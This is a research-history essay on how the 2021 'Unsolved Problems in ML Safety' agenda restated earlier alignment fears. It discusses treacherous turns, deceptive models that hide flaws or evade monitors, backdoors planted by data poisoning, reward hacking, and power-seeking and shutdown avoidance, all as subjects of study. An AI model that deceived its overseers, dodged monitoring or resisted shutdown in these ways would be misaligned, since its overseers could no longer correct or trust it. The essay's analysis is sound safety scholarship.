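# Restating AI Alignment as "ML Safety": The Berkeley Agendas from 2021 On

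## Two research communities and their vocabularies before 2021

ML safety is research on keeping machine-learning systems, programs that learn their behaviour from data, from doing harm. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI gave that name to a research agenda with four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Much of the worry behind the agenda came from older, mostly non-academic writing about "AI alignment" by people who feared that advanced AI would deceive its makers, gather power and perhaps end humanity. The history before 2021 is more complicated than a common criticism of the Berkeley researchers implies. Critics say they gained acceptance in universities by dropping those fears, which assumes that there was one original vocabulary and that it was translated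 at one moment.

### Alignment and the fears behind it

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) asks how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger (2020), uses a broader definition, in which the values may belong to a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A translation app only has to translate on request, but a system that acts unprompted on someone's behalf needs a much fuller grasp of what that person cares about. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger calls the first kind of alignment intent alignment and the second value alignment. Both differ from skill. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could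 translate "apple" into French if a user first typed a short list of translated fruit, but it did not reliably follow a plain instruction.

In this literature, deception is behaviour that misleads overseers because misleading them serves the system's objective. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) explains how it could arise. If programmers give a learning system a slightly wrong objective, they will want to repair it once they notice. A system that can represent its programmers' beliefs and desires can predict that it would no longer pursue its present objective after the repair, so hiding the flaw serves that objective best. For example, a trading program with no penalty for fraud would do better by leaving the fraud out of its reports. Forum writers call the extreme case a "treacherous turn", in which the system behaves well while it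 is weak or watched, then acts against its overseers once it can succeed.

Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because these help with almost any goal. The argument for expecting it relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share subgoals. Taylor and colleagues take their list of subgoals from Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an agent will achieve most objectives better if it keeps its goals unchanged, avoids destruction, uses resources efficiently, gathers more of them and improves its own cognition. They imagine a system looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its users would approve if it rented computers for the search, but would disapprove if it multiplied robotic laboratories that severely damage the biosphere, though the laboratories might work faster. Simple patches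 tend to backfire. For example, a system rewarded for shutting down when people want it to has a reason to make people want to shut it down.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", with extinction as the plainest example. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk of such an event. Critch and Krueger confine themselves to extinction and argue from human fragility. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, oxygen and food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A technology that transformed the Earth, and that nobody could stop, might push one of these conditions out of range as a side effect. In one of their scenarios, autonomous companies take over finance, manufacturing and mining until they can trade among themselves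 and people have nothing left to bargain with, all without any machine going rogue. The weakest part of the argument is the comparison of such a technology to one drawn at random, since no developer would deploy a random system. Critch and Krueger concede that the odds depend on how much care developers take, and they leave open how much would be enough.

An author can keep one of these fears and drop another. A program can mislead a customer about a refund without threatening anyone's survival, and the machine economy would threaten survival even if no program lied. A search for the word "extinction" will miss this kind of change.

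### Forums and conferences

Critch and Krueger observed in 2020 that much of the thinking about x-risk from AI was still informal and non-technical. It appeared mainly on the alignment forums (LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum). Many of the arguments came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in the city of Berkeley that is separate from the university. They typically reasoned from hypothetical systems far more capable than any that existed. MIRI's researchers defended this method in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*. They argued that most of the work of aligning a smarter-than-human system can hardly begin without a working design for one, so researchers should study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise.

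On the forums, people post work without needing a referee's approval and argue about it afterwards. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which rates fields of AI research by how much they might help reduce existential risk, takes 59 minutes to read and is far longer than any conference page limit would allow. It drew 37 comments, several of them from the well-known alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who wrote under their own names.

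Machine-learning researchers publish at three large annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where referees judge a submission without knowing who wrote it. A typical paper defines a task, proposes a method and reports a result on a benchmark, a shared test on which others can try to score higher. An argument about a machine that nobody has built does not fit this format, because it has no task or score. A 2018 blog post, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, describes machine-learning researchers as "very likely to scoff at philosophers" who call their science dangerous. It quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, dismissing worry about superintelligence as "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

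Krueger tells a similar story in *Diary of a Doomer*. Colleagues dismissed Bostrom's book as "philosophy" and Stuart Russell as a relic of the time before machine learning. Russell, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and had begun speaking publicly about the danger in 2013. Krueger campaigns on extinction risk and was writing years after the events, so these memories call for some caution. Talk of extinction may have been frowned upon in this community, but a 2016 survey cited by Critch and Krueger indicates that many of its members did not think the idea absurd. The survey covered researchers who had published at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) the year before. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and 48% wanted society to give research on AI's risks more priority, while 12% wanted less.

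### Four agendas, four names for the danger

By 2015, researchers were already translating between the two communities' vocabularies. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) applied four engineering headings (verification, validity, security and control) first to near-term products and then to systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Their near-term example under validity is a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it dumps its dirt out and cleans it up again. Under long-term control, they discuss systems for which avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources are natural subgoals, and they quote a Stanford study's question about superintelligences that "would threaten humanity". They justify the work by comparing it to home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance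 of a fire is non-negligible. More than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) changed the vocabulary more thoroughly in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described the danger as "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They wrote that discussing accidents did not require superintelligence, and that bringing it in could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking (getting a high score by a trick that defeats the purpose), oversight of tasks that are impractical to check often, safe exploration, and robustness to situations unlike the training data. They illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If rewarded for an environment free of messes, the robot might switch off its own vision, or it might evade oversight,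 a behaviour closely related to deception, by hiding from people so that they cannot tell it about new kinds of mess.

The paper also covers power-seeking, under the heading "penalize influence". Amodei and colleagues considered a quantity from information theory called empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's future actions A and the later state of its surroundings S, or max I(A; S), where the maximum is taken over the ways the agent might choose its actions. Roughly, it measures in bits how precisely the agent can control what happens. An agent locked in a small room scores low and an agent with a key scores higher, so a designer might subtract the score from the reward. Amodei and colleagues explained why this would fail. A button that cuts power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, because it offers only two choices, while a bystander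 who writes down everything the agent does raises the score to its maximum without any harm being done. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash a vase in order to remove the option of breaking it later. Restating a vague fear in information theory gave researchers a measure they could compute and refute within a page, but it also replaced the large impact people feared with precise control.

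Taylor and colleagues, all at MIRI and writing in the same year, kept the older vocabulary. One of their eight topics is how to build systems without default incentives to "manipulate and deceive the operators". Much of the rest overlaps with the accidents paper. They use "inductive ambiguity identification" for the problem of how a classifier could notice that its training data leave the answer open. They retell the story of an army network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. They judged the underlying challenge to be the same as what the accidents paper calls robustness to distributional shift, meaning performance on unfamiliar data.

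In June 2020 Critch, at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Krueger, at the Montreal institute MILA, released a paper with "existential safety" in its title. They reviewed five earlier agendas, including the three above, and found no direct discussion of existential risk in any of them. That is a strict reading of Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who had at least quoted a question about threats to humanity. Critch and Krueger did not consider the omission a fault in itself, since they agreed with Amodei and colleagues that one can discuss accidents without extreme scenarios. But they were uneasy about habitual silence, and their catalogue of hazards includes "discourse impairment", in which people fail to assess existential risk together because alarmism, party politics or an association with science fiction has made it hard to talk about.

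In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger avoided resting their case on superintelligence or on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. They instead defined "prepotent" AI, whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and which no group of people could stop. They wanted the concept to cover AI that could be deadly without being smarter than people, much as a virus can kill its host. They also avoided starting from instrumental convergence, because it seemed to assume that AI systems behave roughly as rational agents. ARCHES therefore discusses extinction but plays down the scheming agent, while the accidents paper keeps the agent and doesn't discuss extinction.

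| Agenda | UC Berkeley author | Main name for the danger | Deception | Power-seeking | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | Russell | Failures of robustness and control | Only as manipulation of reward signals | Shutdown avoidance, resource acquisition | Threat to humanity, in a quotation |
| Amodei and colleagues | Christiano | Accidents | Robot that hides from people | Excess "influence" | Set aside as an extreme scenario |
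| Taylor and colleagues | None | Misalignment with operators' interests | Named directly | Omohundro's five strategies | Not named |
| Critch and Krueger | Critch | Existential risk | Systems that hide capability or misalignment | Unstoppable impact, with or without an agent | Central |

Three of the four agendas had an author at UC Berkeley, and those three differ sharply in how openly they name the worst case. Steinhardt, then at Stanford, and Schulman co-wrote the accidents paper, and both later co-wrote the 2021 agenda. That agenda descends from the "accidents" framing, to which a Berkeley colleague had published the alternative fifteen months earlier.

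### "ML safety" before 2021, and what rebranding means

The label "ML safety" was in use well before Hendrycks and colleagues adopted it, and it had at least two sources. One was safety engineering. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) contains an agenda for "machine learning safety research" and defines safety as minimising both the risk of harmful outcomes and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about the risks. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) uses the same definition, which applies to any system that can do harm, whether or not it is advanced.

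Other work tried to join the two communities. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* uses the phrase "ML safety researchers" for people who could work between the philosophers and the benchmark-minded scientists, and lists the accidents paper as a model. The organisers of *SafeML ICLR 2019*, a workshop at one of the three big machine learning conferences, sorted "ML safety problems" into specification, robustness and assurance, with both reward hacking and fairness under specification. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, described bringing near-term and long-term safety researchers together as a main goal of the workshop. By June 2021 there was enough published work for a survey, *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021). Three months later, Hendrycks and colleagues added a definition that emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks".

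Rebranding here means a change of name and framing, which may or may not change the content. Although the word sounds like an accusation, the alignment side had been renaming things too. A contributor to *Resolved*, a LessWrong discussion of terminology, traces "AI alignment" to Russell's phrase "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay. MIRI's writers adopted the term, and Christiano renamed a blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* sometime between 2016 and 2018. In *Alignment and safety, part one*, Krueger says that "AI safety" was also a broadened name. In this account, people worried about x-risk adopted it around 2015 to gain legitimacy by including problems such as crashing self-driving cars, and "AI existential safety" was introduced later to counter the dilution. A later instalment of *Diary of a Doomer* calls the version of AI safety that reached mainstream researchers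 "sanitized". If Krueger is right, people worried about x-risk had made the bargain that critics attribute to the 2021 agenda about six years earlier.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes a term's manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, from its operative concept, which actually governs how they apply it. A new name can change either concept without changing the other. Definitions and introductions are therefore weak evidence for or against the charge that something went missing. Better evidence is which problems researchers worked on under the new label, and whether a substitute such as empowerment still covered what had made the original fear alarming.

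## The 2021 agenda: what was translated and what was left in

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* sets out twelve research problems, most of them recognisably related to problems in the older alignment literature. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the paper on 28 September 2021 and revised it four times, most recently on 16 June 2022. The current version mentions deception repeatedly, power-seeking in one sentence, and existential risk only in an appendix, under another name.

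### An argument from accidents

Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research by its aim, "making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and long-tail risks (rare events with very large effects). Almost any useful research could claim that aim, but their rule for choosing problems narrows the field. They concentrate on cases where they expect more capable systems to be less safe, or where they expect a problem to get harder within the decade. A chatbot's misleading answers qualify, since a more capable chatbot could mislead people more skilfully, but its spelling mistakes don't, because larger models make fewer of them. Forum writers had worried about such problems too, but mostly in hypothetical machines, whereas the 2021 rule only requires readers to accept a trend.

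Hendrycks and colleagues draw on engineering to argue for starting safety work early. They cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also warn of repeating what happened with the internet, which was designed as an academic tool without safety or security in mind. After decades of patches, its defences are still incomplete and increasingly complex. Safety ideas also need time for scrutiny. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem passed peer review, and it was years before anyone found the flaw.

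Developers also cannot simply borrow the methods of ordinary software engineering. Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions, divided into modules, so they can trace an error to one place and fix it. A trained model's behaviour depends on many numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand, and a short patch cannot remove all its errors.

Hendrycks and colleagues use Boeing as an example of how competition makes all of this worse. They write that the company made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors, took shortcuts and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The end of the introduction cites Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as evidence that safety engineering for powerful technologies is hard and that everyone loses when it fails. It adds that a severe accident can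 keep humanity from enjoying a technology's benefits.

MIRI had argued for an early start too, and competition also drove the machine economy in ARCHES. The 2021 examples involve smaller losses, after which people could try again: airlines went on flying after the 737 MAX crashes, and countries went on building reactors after Chernobyl. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to the older argument when they write that waiting for disasters to spur regulators "cannot prevent catastrophic events from occurring in the first place". The introduction does not add, as a forum writer would have, that the worst catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

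The 75% figure is also weaker support than it looks. It describes aircraft, whose manufacturers settle a design before production begins, while AI developers often retrain and replace their models. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect safety methods from older technologies not to carry over to machine learning. A general lesson such as "start early" may apply better than a particular method, but a figure from aircraft procurement doesn't measure how much early work on ML safety is worth.

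### Four areas, twelve problems

Robustness, the first of the four areas, means that a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions. One of its two problems is handling rare events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and then to each other's reactions, wiping out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. Even stop signs can appear in unusual ways. A self-driving car has to obey one on an LED panel but ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that matching human robustness will not be enough, because people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

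The other problem is adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes. Most research had studied an attacker who may change an input x to x + δ only if ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ is a standard measure of the size of the change and ε is a small fixed limit. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for broader definitions, since real attackers are not always limited to small changes. Malware can evade a detector without resembling any harmless program, and someone trying to fool a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

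Monitoring covers three problems. First, anomaly detectors should warn operators about unfamiliar situations and new kinds of misuse, much as alarms do in a nuclear power plant, with few enough false alarms that operators keep paying attention. In 2021, detectors for large images could not reliably flag new kinds of random noise. Second, a model's outputs should represent what it knows. It should rain on 70% of the days for which a model predicts a 70% chance of rain, and a language model should assert only what it believes. People who cannot tell when to override a model may "cede too much control", one of the main text's few mentions of control passing from people to machines. Third, models may have hidden functionality, such as abilities the designers did not know about. GPT-3 models learned arithmetic as they grew, although nobody had explicitly trained them to.

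Alignment is the largest area, with five problems. It opens with an idea from the forums, that most technologies are tools without goals but future ML systems may be more like agents. Value learning means finding better approximations of what people care about than clicks or watch time. A system must then act on that knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that sociopaths can be intelligent and morally aware without acting morally. Value clarification addresses the chance that people's present values are mistaken or will change. One suggestion is to build systems that can reason about ethics, beginning with one that does well in the philosophy olympiad. Work on unintended consequences would produce cautious agents that prefer actions they can undo.

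The remaining alignment problem is proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while failing the goal itself. In a boat-racing game, a program got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Hendrycks and colleagues use this problem to connect alignment to adversarial robustness, a topic that machine-learning conferences already valued. Suppose a neural network learns to score outcomes as S(x) = U(x) + e(x), where U is what people actually want and e is the network's error. An agent that searches for the highest S will tend to find outcomes where e is large and positive, which is also what an attacker looks for when crafting a misleading input. Learned goals therefore need adversarial robustness. The older definition of robustness was too narrow for this purpose because an agent seeking a high score has no reason to stay within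 a small distance ε of familiar cases.

Systemic safety concerns the surroundings in which people use ML. Intruders could take over a well-behaved model by breaking into the computer it runs on, so one research problem is using ML to defend against cyberattacks. The other is using ML to help leaders make better decisions, for instance with forecasting tools. Although nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War, misunderstandings brought the world close to catastrophe several times.

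*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that this agenda gives "safety" a wider scope than the 2016 accidents paper did, because it adds monitoring and systemic effects. This slightly overstates the difference on monitoring, since oversight was one of the five problems in 2016. But the scope did widen, and critics of the rebranding seldom mention that it now includes more routes to a very large disaster. The 2016 paper covered only accidents, while the 2021 agenda also covers cyberattacks on power grids, help with designing new weapons, and political leaders who misjudge a crisis.

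### Risk as a product

A footnote in the appendix explains how the four areas fit together. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest thinking of risk as a product:

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × harm it does to those exposed

The example is a wet floor. A fan stands for systemic safety because it dries the floor faster, which makes the hazard less common. A warning sign stands for monitoring because it keeps people off the floor, which reduces exposure. A young adult's lower vulnerability stands for robustness, since a young adult who slips is likely to come off better than an elderly person. Alignment makes the system itself less hazardous. The footnote gives no floor example for this, but a floor that never gets slippery would fit. Because the factors multiply, modest progress on several of them can reduce the risk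 substantially. Halving all three cuts it to an eighth.

Breaking risk into factors such as hazard and exposure gave researchers from separate fields a shared account of why their work mattered. It does not exclude the worst case, since it sets no limit on how large the harm can be. But the factors are no longer independent if the hazard, unlike a wet floor with a warning sign, can react to safety measures. If a system can tell when people are watching, better monitoring may change how it behaves under observation while leaving exposure unchanged.

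A second picture in the paper has the same weakness. It shows the research areas as slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so that one slice stops what another lets through. If each of four layers missed one hazard in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one hazard in 10,000 would get past them all. A system that looks for the holes would get through much more often. Hendrycks and colleagues call the model "highly simplified", and elsewhere in the paper they describe the kind of system that would defeat it. Forum writers had treated such a system as the central problem, but in the paper it is one hazard among many.

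### Forum concepts and their counterparts

The paper does not list which new terms correspond to which old ones. For some ideas, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the alignment work they draw on, which comes close to stating the equivalence. For others, the match is an inference from similar content. Hendrycks later confirmed the general pattern in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a forum series that presented many of the same areas as ways to reduce existential risk.

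| Concept in alignment writing | Wording in the 2021 agenda | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Inner optimization | "Intrasystem goals" | Authors' citation |
| Treacherous turn | Backdoors, hidden functionality, "covert behavior" | Inferred from content |
| Instrumental convergence | "Unintended instrumental goals" | Authors' citations and a shared term |
| AI safety via debate | "Adversarial truth-finding process" | Authors' citation |
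| Existential risk | "Permanent catastrophes" | Inferred from content |

**Inner optimization** is the idea that training can produce a model with its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. Its main source is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues approach it through John Gall's *Systemantics*, a 1977 book about how systems fail. They write that when a system breaks a large goal into smaller ones, it creates subsystems that pursue the smaller goals, and a common failure is that "intrasystem goals come first". A sales department that chases its quarterly target at the company's expense would be an example. They cite Hubinger and colleagues for the claim that such goals can steer a system in place of the main objective, and conclude that the system may not pursue the objective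 someone wrote down.

The passage on intrasystem goals keeps that conclusion, which is the central claim of inner optimization, but the mechanism is different. In Gall's account, someone gives the department its target, and an auditor can read it. In the case Hubinger and colleagues considered, the training process keeps whichever internal objective happens to score well, and that objective may not be written anywhere a person could read. They also argued that such a model might behave well during training so that its developers would leave it alone, an idea the passage omits.

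The suggested research fits the problem even less well. To stop models from pursuing unwanted secondary goals, Hendrycks and colleagues propose training agents to behave morally as well as to collect rewards, testing them on ethical dilemmas, and steering chatbots towards friendliness and honesty. All of these target outward behaviour, so a model with a hidden objective could pass every such test. Hendrycks and colleagues must have known this, since they had just explained why the written objective and the real one can differ. Other parts of the agenda are closer to the problem, in particular a proposal to predict what a model can do from its weights alone. But a student who followed the research suggested alongside the problem would end up working on something else.

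The closest equivalent to a treacherous turn in ordinary machine learning is a backdoor, or Trojan. A backdoored model behaves correctly almost all the time, but an attacker has made it misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The paper's example is a face-recognition system that guards a building and lets in anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. An attacker can put the backdoor directly into the model's weights or, more slowly, post a few doctored images, sentences or bits of code online and wait for a developer to scrape them into a training set. Hendrycks and colleagues single out models that would respond to the trigger with "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". They also write of models that "may take unexpected turns", which may be a deliberate echo of the older term.

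Nobody plants a treacherous turn. The system itself would choose the moment, based on whether it expected to succeed, and that moment might never come up in a test. Backdoors are easier to study because whoever planted the fault knows where it is and can check whether a detector finds it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend planting hidden functions for this reason, and they propose contests between attackers and auditors, an idea that later became the Trojan Detection Challenge. They say such a contest could help ground research on hidden functionality in general, so they did not see backdoors as the whole problem. But a detector that works well on planted faults might still miss one that arose in training, and in 2021 there was no evidence either way.

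In the next subsection, Hendrycks and colleagues write that future models may themselves have an incentive to behave covertly, and they offer two precedents. Charles Ofria's digital organisms, which are small computer programs, evolved to detect when they were being observed and "play dead", then behaved differently once the observation ended. Volkswagen built cars that evaded emissions monitors. Advanced agents might likewise deceive people "not out of malice" but because it helps them win human approval, and those that could plan well might hide the deception from their monitors.

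This is recognisably the old fear, stated plainly in the main text. The two precedents show that pressure to pass a test can produce ways around it, but they are not evidence that a trained model would come to plan one. Evolution favoured those of Ofria's organisms that went quiet at the right time, without any reasoning on their part about the observer, and at Volkswagen people designed the evasion. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that such planning by a model is "conceivable".

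The motive for deception has also changed. The system that Taylor and colleagues described in 2016 hid a flaw in its objective so that its programmers would not repair it, while the one in the 2021 agenda misleads people to get a good rating. A system that misleads people for approval has less obvious reason to act against its overseers later, so the second half of the treacherous turn has no real counterpart in the agenda. The paper also classes deception as a "hazardous capability", alongside the ability to write illegal content, which makes it sound like a skill that developers could remove. Hendrycks and colleagues do warn that it may be hard to tell whether such a capability has gone or is merely better hidden.

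**Instrumental convergence.** Hendrycks and colleagues cover this topic in one sentence. They write that unintended instrumental goals such as self-preservation or power-seeking sometimes emerge and that researchers could try to detect and reduce them. They cite *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell co-wrote, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, including Critch. "Sometimes" is a much weaker claim than the second paper's title makes. The sentence also leaves out the reason to expect such goals, which is that power helps with almost any goal, even a harmless-looking one.

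Low tractability, as well as an unreceptive audience, may explain such brevity. In the appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues rate each of the twelve problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same three tests that effective altruists use to compare causes. Unintended consequences, the heading that includes power-seeking, gets the highest score for neglectedness and the lowest for tractability. The low tractability score means they did not expect a large effort to produce much yet, either because the concepts were not ready or because useful work would need far more advanced systems. By their own ratings, then, the topic was a poor choice for a paper about problems "ready for research".

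Existential risk also appears in the importance ratings. A problem gets the lowest of the three scores if progress on it would reduce the risk of catastrophes, the middle score if it would directly reduce risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and the highest if those permanent catastrophes are more plausible. The paper does not define the phrase, but it closely resembles Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which included a permanent and drastic loss of potential as well as extinction. Little else would plausibly rank above an ordinary catastrophe on such a scale.

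None of the twelve problems gets the lowest score, which means Hendrycks and colleagues judged that work on every item, including the stop signs and the malware, would directly reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe. Five problems get the highest score: three in monitoring (anomaly detection, representative outputs and hidden functionality) and two in alignment (value learning and proxy gaming). Both robustness problems, which had the largest existing literature, get the middle score. Judged by these scores, the agenda was about existential risk, but a reader learns this only from the last table in the appendix.

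The appendix also includes deception in one of its five general types of hazard, "Adversaries & Deception", which covers any person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive. Because the definition includes systems, it puts a deceptive model in the same category as a human attacker. A table shows which hazards each of the twelve problems helps to reduce, and it lists six problems for this hazard.

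### From September 2021 to June 2022

The paper became more explicit about power-seeking in later versions, whereas it should have become blander if the aim had been to make it steadily more palatable to academics. The September 2021 text gave only one example of an instrumental goal, self-preservation, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggested finding new settings in which unintended goals would emerge. By June 2022 they had added power-seeking by name, citing Turner and colleagues, and were asking for ways to reduce such goals as well as detect them. They also changed a point about irreversible actions reducing "optionality" to say "humans' optionality", which makes it clearer who stands to lose.

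The passages that did get milder were about business. The early text said powerful systems might receive their goals from "unaligned companies". In the June 2022 version, the same sentence refers to companies that "do not solely pursue the public interest", and the next lines credit many companies with improving human welfare. The early text also described the economy as "not aligned with human values", while the later version says it is not *fully* aligned with *all* of them. Two of the four authors worked for AI companies, but the paper doesn't explain the edits, and they may simply have made the claims more accurate.

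The fourth area changed its name from "External Safety" to "Systemic Safety". Its two problems and nearly all the text under them stayed the same, apart from the new adjective. "External" had suggested that hacking and bad government were outside ML researchers' responsibility, which conflicted with asking them to work on these problems. The later text dropped one research suggestion, which was to have ML generate unexpected inputs that expose bugs in programs, a technique known as fuzzing. Attackers can use fuzzing as easily as defenders can, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues cut it, since they were already advising readers to stick to clearly defensive methods.

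The short description of alignment changed and then changed back. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), an October 2021 preview for general AI readers, described alignment as "steering ML systems". The abstract on the paper's listing page, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not update with the last revision, has "reducing inherent model hazards". The June 2022 text returns to "steering". Steering implies that somebody has a destination in mind and that the system might go elsewhere, which is close to what alignment had meant on the forums. An inherent hazard could be any fault inside a model, from a hidden objective to a tendency to swear, so the phrase fits the risk formula better than it fits the older idea of alignment.

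### What the paper removed, muted and kept

Counting words is a crude test but easy to repeat. In the June 2022 version, excluding text in figures, the terms central to the dispute occur as follows.

| Term | Main text | Appendix | Reference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "decepti-" (deception, deceptive) | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| "power-seeking" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "existential" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "AGI" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
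| "catastrophe" or "catastrophes" | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Seven of the eight uses of "decepti-" in the main text are about models deceiving people, and the eighth is about human attackers. The total for "catastrophe" is less informative than it looks, because in the main text the word refers to regulation that comes too late, organisations that are good at avoiding disasters, and the Cold War. "Catastrophic" also occurs once, in the passage on regulation.

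In the 2021 agenda, the word "existential" appears only in the title of ARCHES. Hendrycks and colleagues' review of earlier agendas describes ARCHES as an extensive commentary on research directions that also discusses "safety when there are multiple stakeholders". That is true of part of it, but the description omits that Critch and Krueger were writing about human extinction. The agenda similarly cites Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which is about technologies that could devastate civilisation, for the possibility that malicious people might use ML in weapons research.

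The paper removed arguments as well as alarming words. The main text has no account of how a deceptive or power-seeking system might cause a permanent catastrophe, and no argument that systems with many different goals would tend to seek power. Those two steps had connected the technical problems to the fate of humanity. Without them, a reader can accept every section of the paper and still believe that people will always be able to learn from AI accidents.

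The 2021 agenda still includes power-seeking and inner optimization but plays them down. Power-seeking gets a sentence, and inner optimization gets a paragraph followed by research proposals that mostly don't address it. The existential stakes are less prominent in the main text than in the appendix, which uses them to rank the problems.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" kept deception, so the charge is wrong about this paper on that point. It explained why a model might deceive its overseers, gave precedents, and asked for detectors, honesty training and tests with planted faults. In some respects it went further than "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in which a robot merely hid from people. It also translated proxy gaming well, and linked it to adversarial robustness, which gave conference researchers a way to work on it. But someone who read only the main text would not learn that the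 paper ranked work on hidden functionality among the best protections against a permanent catastrophe.

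## The reasons given to alignment readers

In October 2021, a few weeks after the agenda came out, Hendrycks explained it to people who already worried about existential risk, writing in issue 167 of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research edited by Rohin Shah. He wrote that he and his co-authors had aimed the paper at ML researchers and had avoided phrases such as "AGI" so as not to alienate them. "To prevent needless dismissiveness", they had also kept existential risks implicit, only hinted at them, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead.

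The note confirms some of what a close reader could only infer from the paper. "Permanent catastrophe" stood for existential risk. Hendrycks connected hidden functionality and backdoors to the treacherous turn, and he wrote that the authors had used systems theory to motivate inner optimization because they expected others to find that argument more convincing. The critics are therefore right that the authors deliberately played down the existential stakes to keep academic readers. Hendrycks gave his reasons in the same note, and at greater length in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the forum series he wrote with Thomas Woodside in 2022.

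### A third of the field

Hendrycks wanted more than a third of ML researchers to work on safety. He later went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2% of them relevant to safety.

He thought the twelve problems needed thousands of people, far more than could come from effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which many alignment researchers belonged. He expected a larger community to make safety methods cheaper and developers more willing to adopt them, and to produce the steady small improvements that "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could not. He did not expect an agenda devoted to AGI alone to attract enough people in time. He wanted to offer ML researchers interesting problems instead of "alignment philosophy arguments", and to try to make safety work prestigious.

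In part of the note, Hendrycks rebuked his readers for "textbook territorialism" and told them to welcome excellent researchers who did not post on forums or subscribe to effective altruism. He warned that the field would not grow if its founders sneered at topics such as adversarial robustness, which matter for present and future systems.

Hendrycks also defended the agenda's emphasis on deep learning for text and images. Many alignment researchers worked instead on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, often in toy settings such as gridworlds, where it moves from square to square on a small board. He agreed that an existential catastrophe would probably require agents that are good at long sequences of decisions. But most ML researchers worked on text and images, and he thought people could often study the relevant problems better there. This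 reason did not depend on academics' reluctance to discuss extinction.

### Twelve problems with two sets of reasons

Hendrycks then explained how each problem related to existential risk. The table puts those explanations beside examples and reasons from the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Problem | For ML researchers | For alignment readers |
|---|---|---|
| Rare events | Flash Crash, odd stop signs | A powerful system could start optimising the wrong thing in a novel situation |
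| Adversarial robustness | Malware, copyright filters | Learned stand-ins for human values must withstand systems that search for their errors |
| Anomaly detection | Alarms for operators, new kinds of misuse | Spotting deceptive or rogue systems and engineered microbes |
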